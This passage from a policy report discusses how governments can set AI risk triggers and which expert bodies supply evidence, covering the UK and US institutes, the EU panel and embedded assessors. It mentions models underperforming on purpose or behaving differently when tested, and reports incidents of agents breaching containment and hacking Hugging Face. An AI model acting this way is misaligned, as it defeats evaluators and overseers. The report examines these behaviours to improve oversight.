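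Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's judgment, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled whether METR's judgment was right. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but argued that the redacted details could show competitors how to go faster.

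That is a serious reason, since an indicator that speeds up the race it measures would be a poor safety tool. But it doesn't apply to letting a few cleared government analysts read the evidence in a secure room. Until such analysts have read it, a ministry using this indicator is relying mainly on METR's reputation.

### Assumption-based planning and adaptive pathways

RAND analysts developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet threat behind many of the Army's plans was disappearing. Planners list the assumptions a plan relies on and pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime). For each of these, they choose a signpost, an observable sign that the assumption is failing. They also look for shaping actions, which make the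 assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

An early-access policy assumes that open models take a few months to catch up with closed ones. The measured lag is the signpost for whether that assumption still holds. The government could shape events by persuading developers to hold back open weights until grid operators have made repairs, and it could hedge by drilling staff to restart the grid by hand. The government still has no agreement on what to do if the lag falls to five weeks.

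Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands described *dynamic adaptive policy pathways* in 2013, using water management as their example. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal, and which measures could replace it. The same conditions may arrive in 2040 in one scenario and 2080 in another. People who disagree about the speed of change can therefore agree on one plan, provided they keep monitoring those conditions and decide to switch early enough for the next measure to be ready in time.

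London's flood defences are the standard example. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, sets out several combinations of measures, from higher walls to a new barrier, rather than committing to one forecast of sea level. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the existing defences. To work out when to decide on each measure, it starts from the water level at which the existing defences would no longer be good enough and works back through the years needed for planning and construction. If the sea rises faster, the agency has to decide sooner. In its 2023 update, it brought forward the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

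The agency also monitors how often the barrier closes, but it needs other indicators too. In the winter of 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times, far more than in any previous winter, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. If the agency had based the decision to build a new barrier on closures alone, construction might have started decades too early.

AI policy can copy this plan's structure more easily than its pace. Sea level rises by millimetres a year, public gauges measure it, and nobody can make it look lower by choosing a different gauge. An AI indicator can double within a few months, and the company that owns the data may lose money if the indicator is high.

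A complete trigger has an indicator, a level, an owner, an action and an expiry date. The indicator for the official's trigger might be the share of planted flaws in the private grid test that a new open-weight model exploits without help, with the level set at 20 per cent. The owner is the head of the national cyber security agency, who must have the legal power to act. If the trigger had no owner, everyone could wait for somebody else to act. Within 48 hours of the result, the agency head sends operators the list of flaws and orders them to install repairs or disconnect the affected systems. The trigger expires on 30 June 2027 unless the ministry reviews and renews it, because a level chosen for the models of 2026 could otherwise remain in force until operators are so used to false alarms that they ignore a real one.

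### How much evidence to wait for

Acting makes sense when the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, is greater than the loss that acting would cause. In the invented example at the start, this rule justified early access when the probability was above about 7 per cent and a delay when it was above 60 per cent.

Suppose the official starts with a 5 per cent probability that criminals would win the race with a given model. She has a test that detects 80 per cent of such models and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 models, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 harmless ones. A flagged model would therefore have about a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous (40 out of 135).

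If a second, independent test of the same quality also flags the model, 32 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones remain, so the probability that the model is dangerous rises to about 77 per cent. Her best decision is to let the release go ahead at 5 per cent, ask for early access at 30 per cent, and press for a delay at 77 per cent.

The two tests need to be independent, because tests that share planted flaws or a scoring method tend to make the same mistakes. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms instead of a tenth, the probability that a model is dangerous after two alarms is only about 40 per cent, and she should stay with early access. Requiring two alarms also misses more dangerous models, since both tests will catch only 32 of the 50. One alarm should be enough for an action that imposes little burden.

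### How early a trigger has to fire

A trigger has to be set below the dangerous level because the indicator keeps rising while people carry out the response. If the response takes six months and the indicator doubles every three months, the indicator will double twice before the response is ready, so the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. In general, if *D* is the dangerous level, *R* the response time and *T* the doubling time, the trigger should be set at *D* × 2^(−*R*/*T*).

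| Response time | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% of the dangerous level | 79% | 63% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 12 months | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

Suppose a ministry considers models dangerous once they can complete hacking tasks that take a person a month, or about 170 hours of work. If the ministry needs six months to respond, and the length of tasks models can complete doubles every three months, its trigger would have to be about 42 hours. That is close to what the best models could do on software tasks in November 2026, so the ministry would have to start now, while the danger still looked remote, which is politically difficult.

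In practice, the margin has to be larger. If the ministry measures only every three months, a model just below the trigger at one measurement could be at twice that level by the next, so the trigger should be set at an eighth of the dangerous level. The ministry also loses more than three and a half months of warning if the true level is 2.3 times the measured one, a measurement error of the size that one reanalysis of METR's time horizons allowed for.

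An earlier trigger also causes more false alarms, because progress might slow before it reaches the dangerous level. Judging by the table, responding faster is a better remedy. If the indicator doubles every six weeks, a ministry that needs a year to respond must act at less than a hundredth of the dangerous level, where almost any measurement would be noise, while one that needs a month can wait until the indicator reaches 63 per cent of that level. Writing the order to operators in advance, and settling who pays for the repairs, may therefore help more than a better test.

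### Triggers that fail

Developers can game a threshold. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, where a high score was good publicity. A government test for dangerous capabilities creates the opposite incentive, and a company could submit a version trained to do badly at hacking. The model might also do badly without anyone intending it, because models' answers change so much when a prompt mentions a test. Testers can reduce the problem by testing the version that customers use, and by trying to train away any underperformance before they score it. A government can also keep a threshold secret, as the United States does with a classified one, but then honest developers can't prepare for it.

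Some thresholds are almost impossible to measure. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that a reassessment could be triggered when AI systems have substantially automated more than 50 per cent of AI research. If coding is half of the work and AI does nine-tenths of the coding, the automated share is 45 per cent by hours, but it may be close to zero if measured by who chose the research direction. Surveying staff doesn't solve this measurement problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. In an early-2025 experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

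A regulator could reverse the burden of proof, so that the trigger fires unless the developer shows by a set date that it is below the threshold. This would give developers a reason to build good measurements. It would also punish honest developers for a measurement problem nobody has solved, so the triggered action should be mild, such as letting an outside team examine the data.

A trigger can also be met when no one has planned a response. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and Sarma and colleagues point out that policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. They conclude that officials should use indicators to structure regular assessment rather than to trigger automatic responses, because thresholds are hard to choose in advance and the right response depends on circumstances.

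Their caution makes most sense for disruptive or irreversible actions. For minor ones it is risky, because a body that has promised only to reassess can do so indefinitely, much as the European ministers did while attacks spread in the FlowGPT exercise. A reasonable compromise is to make the meeting, the warning to operators and the extra testing automatic, and leave the delay or the shutdown to judgment. Before anyone sets a trigger level, the people named in the plan should also carry out the action in a drill. All four *Robot Insurgency* groups wanted to shut machines down but none knew how, so an earlier alarm alone would not have enabled them to do it.

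Anthropic raised a different difficulty in November 2026 when it declared, based on expectation, that a threshold in its safety policy had been met. The threshold is for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, it expressed less certainty in its private report, which gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

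METR published that review on 5 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A document about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the document is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

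There is a good argument for triggers of this kind. If preparation takes six months, waiting for an observed doubling means starting six months late. Acting on an expected doubling is another way of setting the trigger below the dangerous level. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, it could also take a long time to be certain whether the figure has passed 2.

Outsiders can't check a company's expectation as they can check a test score. A company could declare a threshold met early because that suits its lawyers, or keep saying it expects to stay just below it. One remedy is for the company to publish its expectation as a forecast, with a probability, a date and the measurement that will settle the question. For example, it might give an 80 per cent chance that an outside evaluator finds a doubling by next June. After a few such forecasts, everyone could see whether the company's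 expectations were calibrated.

### Sharing if-then plans

A ministry's trigger may depend on what other organisations do when their own triggers are met. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of if-then plans to reveal these dependencies. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts. It might discover that a developer plans to give grid operators two weeks' warning of a dangerous model, while the operators' plan assumes they will have a month to install repairs.

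Mengesha draws on fields that already coordinate in advance. The International Health Regulations oblige countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the nuclear industry has a shared vocabulary for classifying incidents, so nobody has to negotiate definitions during an emergency. He also cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among players who want to cooperate. The registry would address only part of that problem, because it could show each company what the others intend to do, but not how capable a model has to be before it causes a disaster.

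Companies may refuse to publish triggers because doing so limits managers' freedom and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. A company that slows down also bears the losses itself, while everybody shares the benefits. Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts, and would have companies post bonds that they lose if they don't act when their trigger is met.

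The bond might backfire because a company that stands to lose money once its trigger is met has a new reason to find that it hasn't been met, so someone else would have to take the measurement. Companies could also file vague plans that are easy to keep. Some conditional plans might make things worse. Under Anthropic's policy, as Mengesha describes it, the company can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If several companies adopted such a clause, the least careful could set the standard for all of them.

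A security ministry would worry more that attackers could learn from the registry exactly how much they can do before anybody responds. Mengesha would make the scenarios widely available and restrict access to the plans. This helps, but a collection of every operator's crisis plans would still be an attractive target for theft. A small version could avoid much of this risk. The official could bring one developer, two grid operators and the cyber security agency into a room with paper copies of their plans for a single scenario, and keep the copies there afterwards.

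### Emergency preparedness in China

AI triggers could fit into China's existing emergency system. The country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025, a new national plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that define ten categories and four severity levels for incidents involving generative AI.

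Zhang and colleagues argue that *frontier safety policies* could be used to carry out the first two phases, preparedness and early warning. In such a policy, a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if its model crosses a threshold for a dangerous capability. The developer would prepare by choosing the tests, thresholds and safeguards, and would get early warning by running the tests at fixed intervals. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to evaluate catastrophic risks and maintain frontier safety policies.

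In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, published a voluntary framework that sets such thresholds, with yellow lines for early warning and red lines for unacceptable risk. A model near a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line can face limits on further development or release. The distance between the two lines should depend on how long developers need to respond. If they need six months to build safeguards and the capability doubles every three months, a yellow line at half the level of the red one would give them only three months' warning.

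Under the proposal, Chinese regulators would have to look well beyond the focus of current rules, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge deal mainly with content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe. Seventeen companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but a promise to test is of limited use to anyone else if the results stay private. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. If developers also write their own thresholds, as they do in most Western policies, the regulator will need enough technical staff to judge whether those thresholds are strict or merely convenient for the developer.

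Open weights are a harder problem because several leading Chinese developers release them and can't recall a model after a bad test. For these models, the tests, the yellow line and the decision all have to come before release, and planners of the emergency system's later phases have to assume that attackers will still have access to the model.

Zhang and colleagues' proposal deals mainly with prevention, and they compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A foreign ministry would also want to know what happens after an incident begins. China's four severity levels, California's 24-hour rule and the EU's two-day limit define reportable events differently, so the same rogue agent could be reported in one jurisdiction but not in another. American and Chinese officials could agree on a common scale for AI incidents, as governments did for nuclear ones, without either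 side revealing a model or accepting a limit on its research. This makes the scale one of the easier things to negotiate before they need it.

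## The expert bodies that supply evidence to governments

A common scale for AI incidents is of little use to a government that has nobody who can judge how serious an incident was. The trigger for grid software also depends on people to plant the flaws, run the model and get the result to the head of the cyber security agency in time. Governments mostly leave this work to expert bodies, which differ in their access, legal mandate, independence, speed and route to a decision-maker.

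Access means access to both AI models and classified information. A body that only reads published papers will learn about a dangerous model when everyone else does, and one without security clearances can't find out whether a foreign agency is already using it. A legal mandate lets a body insist on access instead of asking for it. Its independence depends on who can cut its budget, dismiss its members or edit its reports. Speed matters to the official with the power stations because she has three weeks. A route to a decision-maker means that a named person with the power to act must receive the body's findings.

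A government can improve how evidence reaches its decision-makers without any better science. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how the US government might run its own AGI programme, describes CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

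These properties tend to conflict. Developers give the most access to people they trust, and ministers listen most readily to staff they can dismiss.

| Body | Access | Legal mandate | Independence | Speed | Route to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (tests models) | Models, by agreement with developers | None in statute | Part of a ministry | Weeks | Ministers and security agencies |
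| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (tests models) | Models, by agreement with developers | None in statute as of March 2026 | Part of the Commerce Department | Weeks | Commerce secretary, through a parent agency |
| UK Government Office for Science (writes scenarios) | Other departments' evidence | None in statute | Civil servants | Months, or days in an emergency | Prime minister and cabinet |
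| International AI Safety Report (reviews research) | Published research | Request from governments at a summit | Independent chair and writers | Yearly, with updates | None fixed |
| UN scientific panel on AI (reviews research) | Published research | General Assembly resolution | Members serve in a personal capacity | Yearly | A UN meeting of governments |
| EU scientific panel (advises and warns) | Company documents, if the Commission agrees to demand them | EU AI Act | Rules on members' jobs and contracts | Two weeks to process a warning | The EU's AI Office |
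| METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Agreement with the company | Company can require narrow redactions | Continuing access | Published reports |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Within an agreed scope | Agreements with the company | Company can redact and request delays | Depends on the scope | Published reports |
| Office of Net Assessment (long-range analysis) | Military secrets | Pentagon directive | Answers to the defence secretary | Months or years | Defence secretary |

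The EU panel has one of the strongest legal positions in the table, but it cannot itself demand documents. METR's staff at Anthropic see far more than the panel does, though they have no legal right to that access.

### Institutes that test models

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers try to get models to help with hacking or biological weapons, and check whether the developer's safeguards hold. No law requires developers to cooperate. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet let the institute test their models before release. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

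The American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, counts only 20 to 30 full-time staff. The America First Policy Institute, founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, published the paper. CAISI had received $30 million since its founding and had no regular annual budget, while Britain had committed more than $330 million to its institute. The totals cover different periods, so they don't give a precise comparison of annual spending, but CAISI clearly has less money.

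CAISI also struggles to recruit. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at $195,200, whereas Mahmood puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. Its small staff has many duties. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan alone gave it 15 tasks, from testing models for biological risks to helping organise a hackathon. A June 2026 executive order also gave a role to the National Security Agency, which has long experience of handling secrets.

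Both institutes depend on companies for their information. A developer that dislikes a report can offer less time with its next model, and testers who expect this may soften their conclusions without being asked. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that voluntary sharing will probably not be enough as transparency costs companies more. It recommends that the White House's science office and CAISI draw up a plan for compulsory testing now, in case they need it. This is a sensible precaution, because the plan takes little work to write and gives companies a reason to keep cooperating.

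The UK Government Office for Science, which wrote the British scenarios, does not run its own tests. It supports the government's chief scientific adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet, so it has unusually good access to decision-makers. Its ordinary projects take months, but in an emergency it supports the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the chief adviser can assemble from outside scientists within days.

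During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government did not publish SAGE's membership until May 2020, more than three months after the group's first meeting on the virus. Until then, outside scientists could not easily tell which disciplines were missing. A similar group for AI would have better reasons for secrecy, because its evidence might reveal how to attack a power station. But it could still publish its members' names and fields, so that outsiders could notice if it lacked expertise in, for example, power grids.

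### Evidence that many governments share

Most governments cannot test frontier models. The International AI Safety Report gives them a common summary of the research. Governments asked for it at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs a team of about 100 experts, and nominees of some 30 countries advise them. The team reviews published evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

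The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter Key Updates came out in between, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their risks, and one in November on safeguards. Such updates are necessary because yearly editions can't keep up with the pace of AI.

The report can save negotiators from arguing about basic facts, and a minister in a small country without its own laboratory can cite it. It won't help with a particular model due for release in three weeks, because its writers can only review published work.

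The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel is meant to produce a yearly summary for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so a defence ministry will get little from it about AI in command systems or weapons, though the panel can consider criminals who use AI to attack a power station.

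Few people specialize in frontier AI, so these bodies compete for them and sometimes share them. Bengio, for instance, is also a member of the EU's scientific panel. When two bodies agree, officials should check how many people wrote for both, because shared authors make the agreement less independent.

### The EU's qualified alert

The European Commission appointed 60 experts to its AI Act scientific panel on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms and mainly advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's rules on *general-purpose AI models*, which include frontier models. They can also issue a *qualified alert*, a formal warning that the AI Office must assess. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out most of the procedure.

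1. Suspicion. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. Under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*, they need reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
2. Evidence. The panel cannot order a company to hand over documents. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to arrange this, provided that a third of the panel (20 of 60) agrees. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, and can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task may read what arrives.
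3. Vote. A majority of all members, or 31 of 60, must support the alert.
4. Submission. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, with the facts, its reasons and a contact at the company. It can correct or withdraw the alert later.
5. Assessment. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. It can ask for more information, in which case the two weeks don't begin until the alert is complete.
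6. Decision. The AI Office either closes the alert or, after informing the board of member states' representatives, takes action.

At the last step, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to reduce the risk. The alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, which obliges its developer to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents (*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

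An alert would barely work for a release three weeks away. If the panel already had its evidence and voted on the first day, the AI Office could take two weeks to decide, leaving one week to act. If the panel needed documents, the AI Office's two decisions could take four weeks, plus time for the company's reply and the vote. The procedure is better suited to a model already on the market or to a series of incidents.

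The panel appears not to have issued a qualified alert by late November 2026. Neither the European Commission's page on the panel's members and meetings, updated on 5 November, nor an account of the panel's work published on 25 November mentions one. The regulation doesn't clearly require the Commission to announce an alert, so a confidential one remains possible.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full investigative powers a year later. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have issued an alert for ten of those twelve months. Selecting the members took more than eight months after applications closed, long enough for METR's time horizon to double nearly three times.

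So far, the AI Office has acted without an alert. It sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The next requests followed incidents in which companies lost control of their own models. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated these incidents as the first real test of the law.

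The panel held a special meeting about them on 9 October and then helped to write the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to account for every case in which a model breached containment, and say whether it affected the EU and what they had since changed. Experts influenced an investigation within weeks, without a vote by 31 members. An alert would matter more if the AI Office were reluctant to investigate.

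In that situation, however, the panel would depend on the same office it was trying to persuade to act. The AI Office can refuse a request to obtain documents, but it has to give reasons. It can also close an alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for doing so or to tell the member states. Requiring the office to give written reasons for closing an alert, with a copy to the member states' board, would make it harder to dismiss a warning quietly.

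Companies also supply much of the evidence, so asking better questions helps only up to a point unless someone can verify the answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. They object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

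The panel's independence rules are hard to apply because the field is small. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their judgment, and they must publish their interests. But many of the people who understand frontier models best work for organisations that test them with the developers' permission. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which now assesses models inside OpenAI. The panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest, should therefore be careful about who handles a case involving OpenAI, although Hobbhahn's experience is valuable and this connection doesn't show that he has broken any rule.

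### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

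Assessors embedded in a company can learn things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as whether staff ignored a warning during training. They can also ask follow-up questions when an answer is vague. The greatest advantage for officials could be early warning, because an embedded assessor may know about a dangerous capability months before the model is released.

An official will benefit from an assessment only if the assessor can share the findings with her. Anthropic has already redacted key evidence from METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up. OpenAI's right to request a delay could matter even more for her, since a report that arrives four weeks late is useless for a decision due in three. Governments could fix much of this by requiring companies to let assessors send an unredacted copy to a few cleared officials. *Democratic Governance of Frontier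 AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests a similar arrangement for companies' own safety reports, in which the public gets the redacted version and a regulator gets the full one.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison leaves out the examiners' legal powers. A bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the examiner, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Even with legal powers, examiners can be too deferential to banks, as a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its own had been before the financial crisis. Assessors who share an office and a canteen with the people they assess could also become too deferential, so rotating them every year or two would be a reasonable precaution.

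OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the law require regular assessments of this kind and that CAISI certify the organisations that carry them out. Private assessors can pay competitive salaries and may grow faster than a government agency. Khan replies that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent. Khan seems right about the most sensitive work, such as checking whether a model could help a foreign state attack the grid, because the assessor would need secret intelligence to judge the answer.

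### A foresight unit inside the security apparatus

Most of these bodies measure models or summarise research. Somebody still has to keep asking which futures the government is unprepared for, run the exercises, and update the triggers when the technology changes. One option is to give that job to a small unit close to the people who handle defence and intelligence.

The usual model is the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. A CNAS (2025) essay traces the office to a 1973 agreement between Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, who wanted the defence secretary to have independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union. Andrew Marshall, its first director, ran it until 2015. In a *net assessment*, analysts study both sides together. They ask how the two countries' forces, economies and habits would fare against each other, and where each country is weak, rather than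 only counting Soviet tanks.

Governments need this kind of comparison for AI. A test can show that an American model finds more software flaws than a Chinese one, but not which country would fare worse in a crisis. That also depends on how many chips each country has, how its armed forces use the models and how fast its grid operators install repairs. Only people with access to intelligence can combine all of this information. A unit that reports privately to one powerful reader can also report unwelcome findings, for example that a favourite weapons programme will be useless by 2030.

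Hastings-Woodhouse similarly proposes that a government AGI project have a geopolitics division to track rivals' progress and prepare detailed plans for events such as the theft of a model's parameters or a threat of military action. These plans would be just as useful if private companies kept building the models. The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio created in 2025, could do part of this work. Mahmood wants Congress to write the bureau into law and give it more influence over other agencies.

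The recent history of the Office of Net Assessment illustrates the risk of political pressure on expert bodies. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure in a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2025). Civilian employees were to move to other jobs, and military staff were to return to their services. *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that Hegseth intended to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities. The Pentagon has since restored it with a smaller budget, according to the Wikipedia article *Office of Net Assessment*.

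The Independent reported that Senator Chuck Grassley, who had called the office wasteful for years, welcomed its closure and said it would save more than $20 million a year. That is about one dollar in every 42,500 of the Pentagon's budget. So much of the office's work is secret that outsiders can't easily judge whether even this small sum was wasted, and its admirers have the same difficulty proving that it was worth keeping. An AI unit could avoid some of this difficulty by sealing its forecasts and publishing them, with the outcomes, five years later.

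Creating a unit by law gives it only limited protection. Congress created the Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 so that the armed services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth was still able to reorganise it. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to him citing an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which found that the changes had "reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee" weapons tests. Although the letter comes from political opponents, Congress's own watchdog carried out the audit. A law creating a foresight unit would therefore also need to set a minimum staff and give the director a fixed term.

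### A stronger technical institute

CNAS, the America First Policy Institute and OpenAI would all rather build on CAISI than create a new agency. CAISI already has technical staff and agreements with developers, so it could start sooner. The people who test each new model are also well placed to notice when models are improving faster than expected.

Mahmood gives the fullest account of how CAISI could do foresight. Companies would send it voluntary, confidential reports on where AI is heading. CAISI would also help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign developers. It would then combine the company reports and the intelligence in a quarterly report, with a secret annex, for the national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and congressional committees. Mahmood recommends a budget of $50 million to $100 million a year. He argues that a small office extrapolating trends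 in computing could have foreseen, years in advance, the electricity shortage that now holds back American data centres.

That example is persuasive but chosen in hindsight, like the surprises that Chorev and Predd discuss. CAISI's record would be easier to judge if every quarterly report included a few forecasts with probabilities and dates.

CNAS focuses on how the government would reach decisions. Under its plan, CAISI would lead the government's work on AI risks, while a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would prepare contingency plans and report regularly to Congress. Officials would then have a response ready when CAISI found a dangerous capability. The plan also includes regular exercises with companies and a review after each incident.

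OpenAI goes further on access. It wants the most capable models to undergo a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, and wants CAISI's director to report to a senior cabinet member. It also wants CAISI to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development, which governments currently have no reliable way to track. But CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

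Khan points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, each evaluation takes four weeks, and the deadline is six weeks. If five developers submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes two in time and the other three can go on sale unevaluated. A race between developers would make simultaneous submissions more likely. OpenAI has an interest in a regulator that can't stop a release, though a firm deadline also protects companies from delays caused by a slow agency. Anthropic's competing proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its evaluation.

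The methods are another weakness. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with the developers, and Khan warns that a body which keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company involved. CAISI can hardly do without the companies' knowledge, but it could publish each proposed change for comment and keep a set of tests that no developer helped design.

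Mahmood's plan has a different conflict. He wants a law to protect CAISI from political turnover, but he also wants the center to help companies ask for deregulation and to oppose foreign rules such as the EU AI Act. An office that has helped a company get rid of a rule may find it awkward to report that the company's model is dangerous. Foreign governments would also have less reason to trust its findings. It would be safer to give the promotional work to another part of the Commerce Department.

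Even without that conflict, foresight would compete with testing for the same few people. A model due for release next week will seem more urgent than an exercise about 2029, so the foresight team would need its own staff and budget within the institute.

### A panel at arm's length

The third design is a panel of outside experts whom ministers can consult but not instruct. Its greatest strength is credibility. Members who keep their university posts have less to lose by contradicting a minister, and other countries may accept findings that they would dismiss from the Pentagon. A panel can also include people whom a testing laboratory has little reason to hire, such as grid engineers, economists and specialists on China.

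The EU panel has the usual drawbacks of part-time members and limited access to information. The example of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, suggests that a government can avoid the second problem. The office is independent of ministers, and a 2011 law gives it a right to the government information it reasonably needs for its work. An AI panel with a similar right, a few cleared members and a permanent staff could run exercises and read test results without belonging to the agencies it advises. It would still need a separate legal power to get information from companies.

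Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over a government AGI project, including the power to block the training of a new model. This would stop leaders from ignoring a warning in order to move faster. But it would also let experts decide questions that their expertise alone doesn't qualify them to settle.

In the invented example of the grid model, a delay was the best choice only above a 60 per cent probability of danger. Experts can estimate the probability, but the 60 per cent threshold depends on how much harm a delay does compared with a blackout. Setting it therefore means weighing inconvenience to one group against danger to another. A panel that only recommends a delay has made that judgement without disclosing it. The same problem arises in setting the level of a trigger, which depends partly on how many false alarms people should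 have to tolerate.

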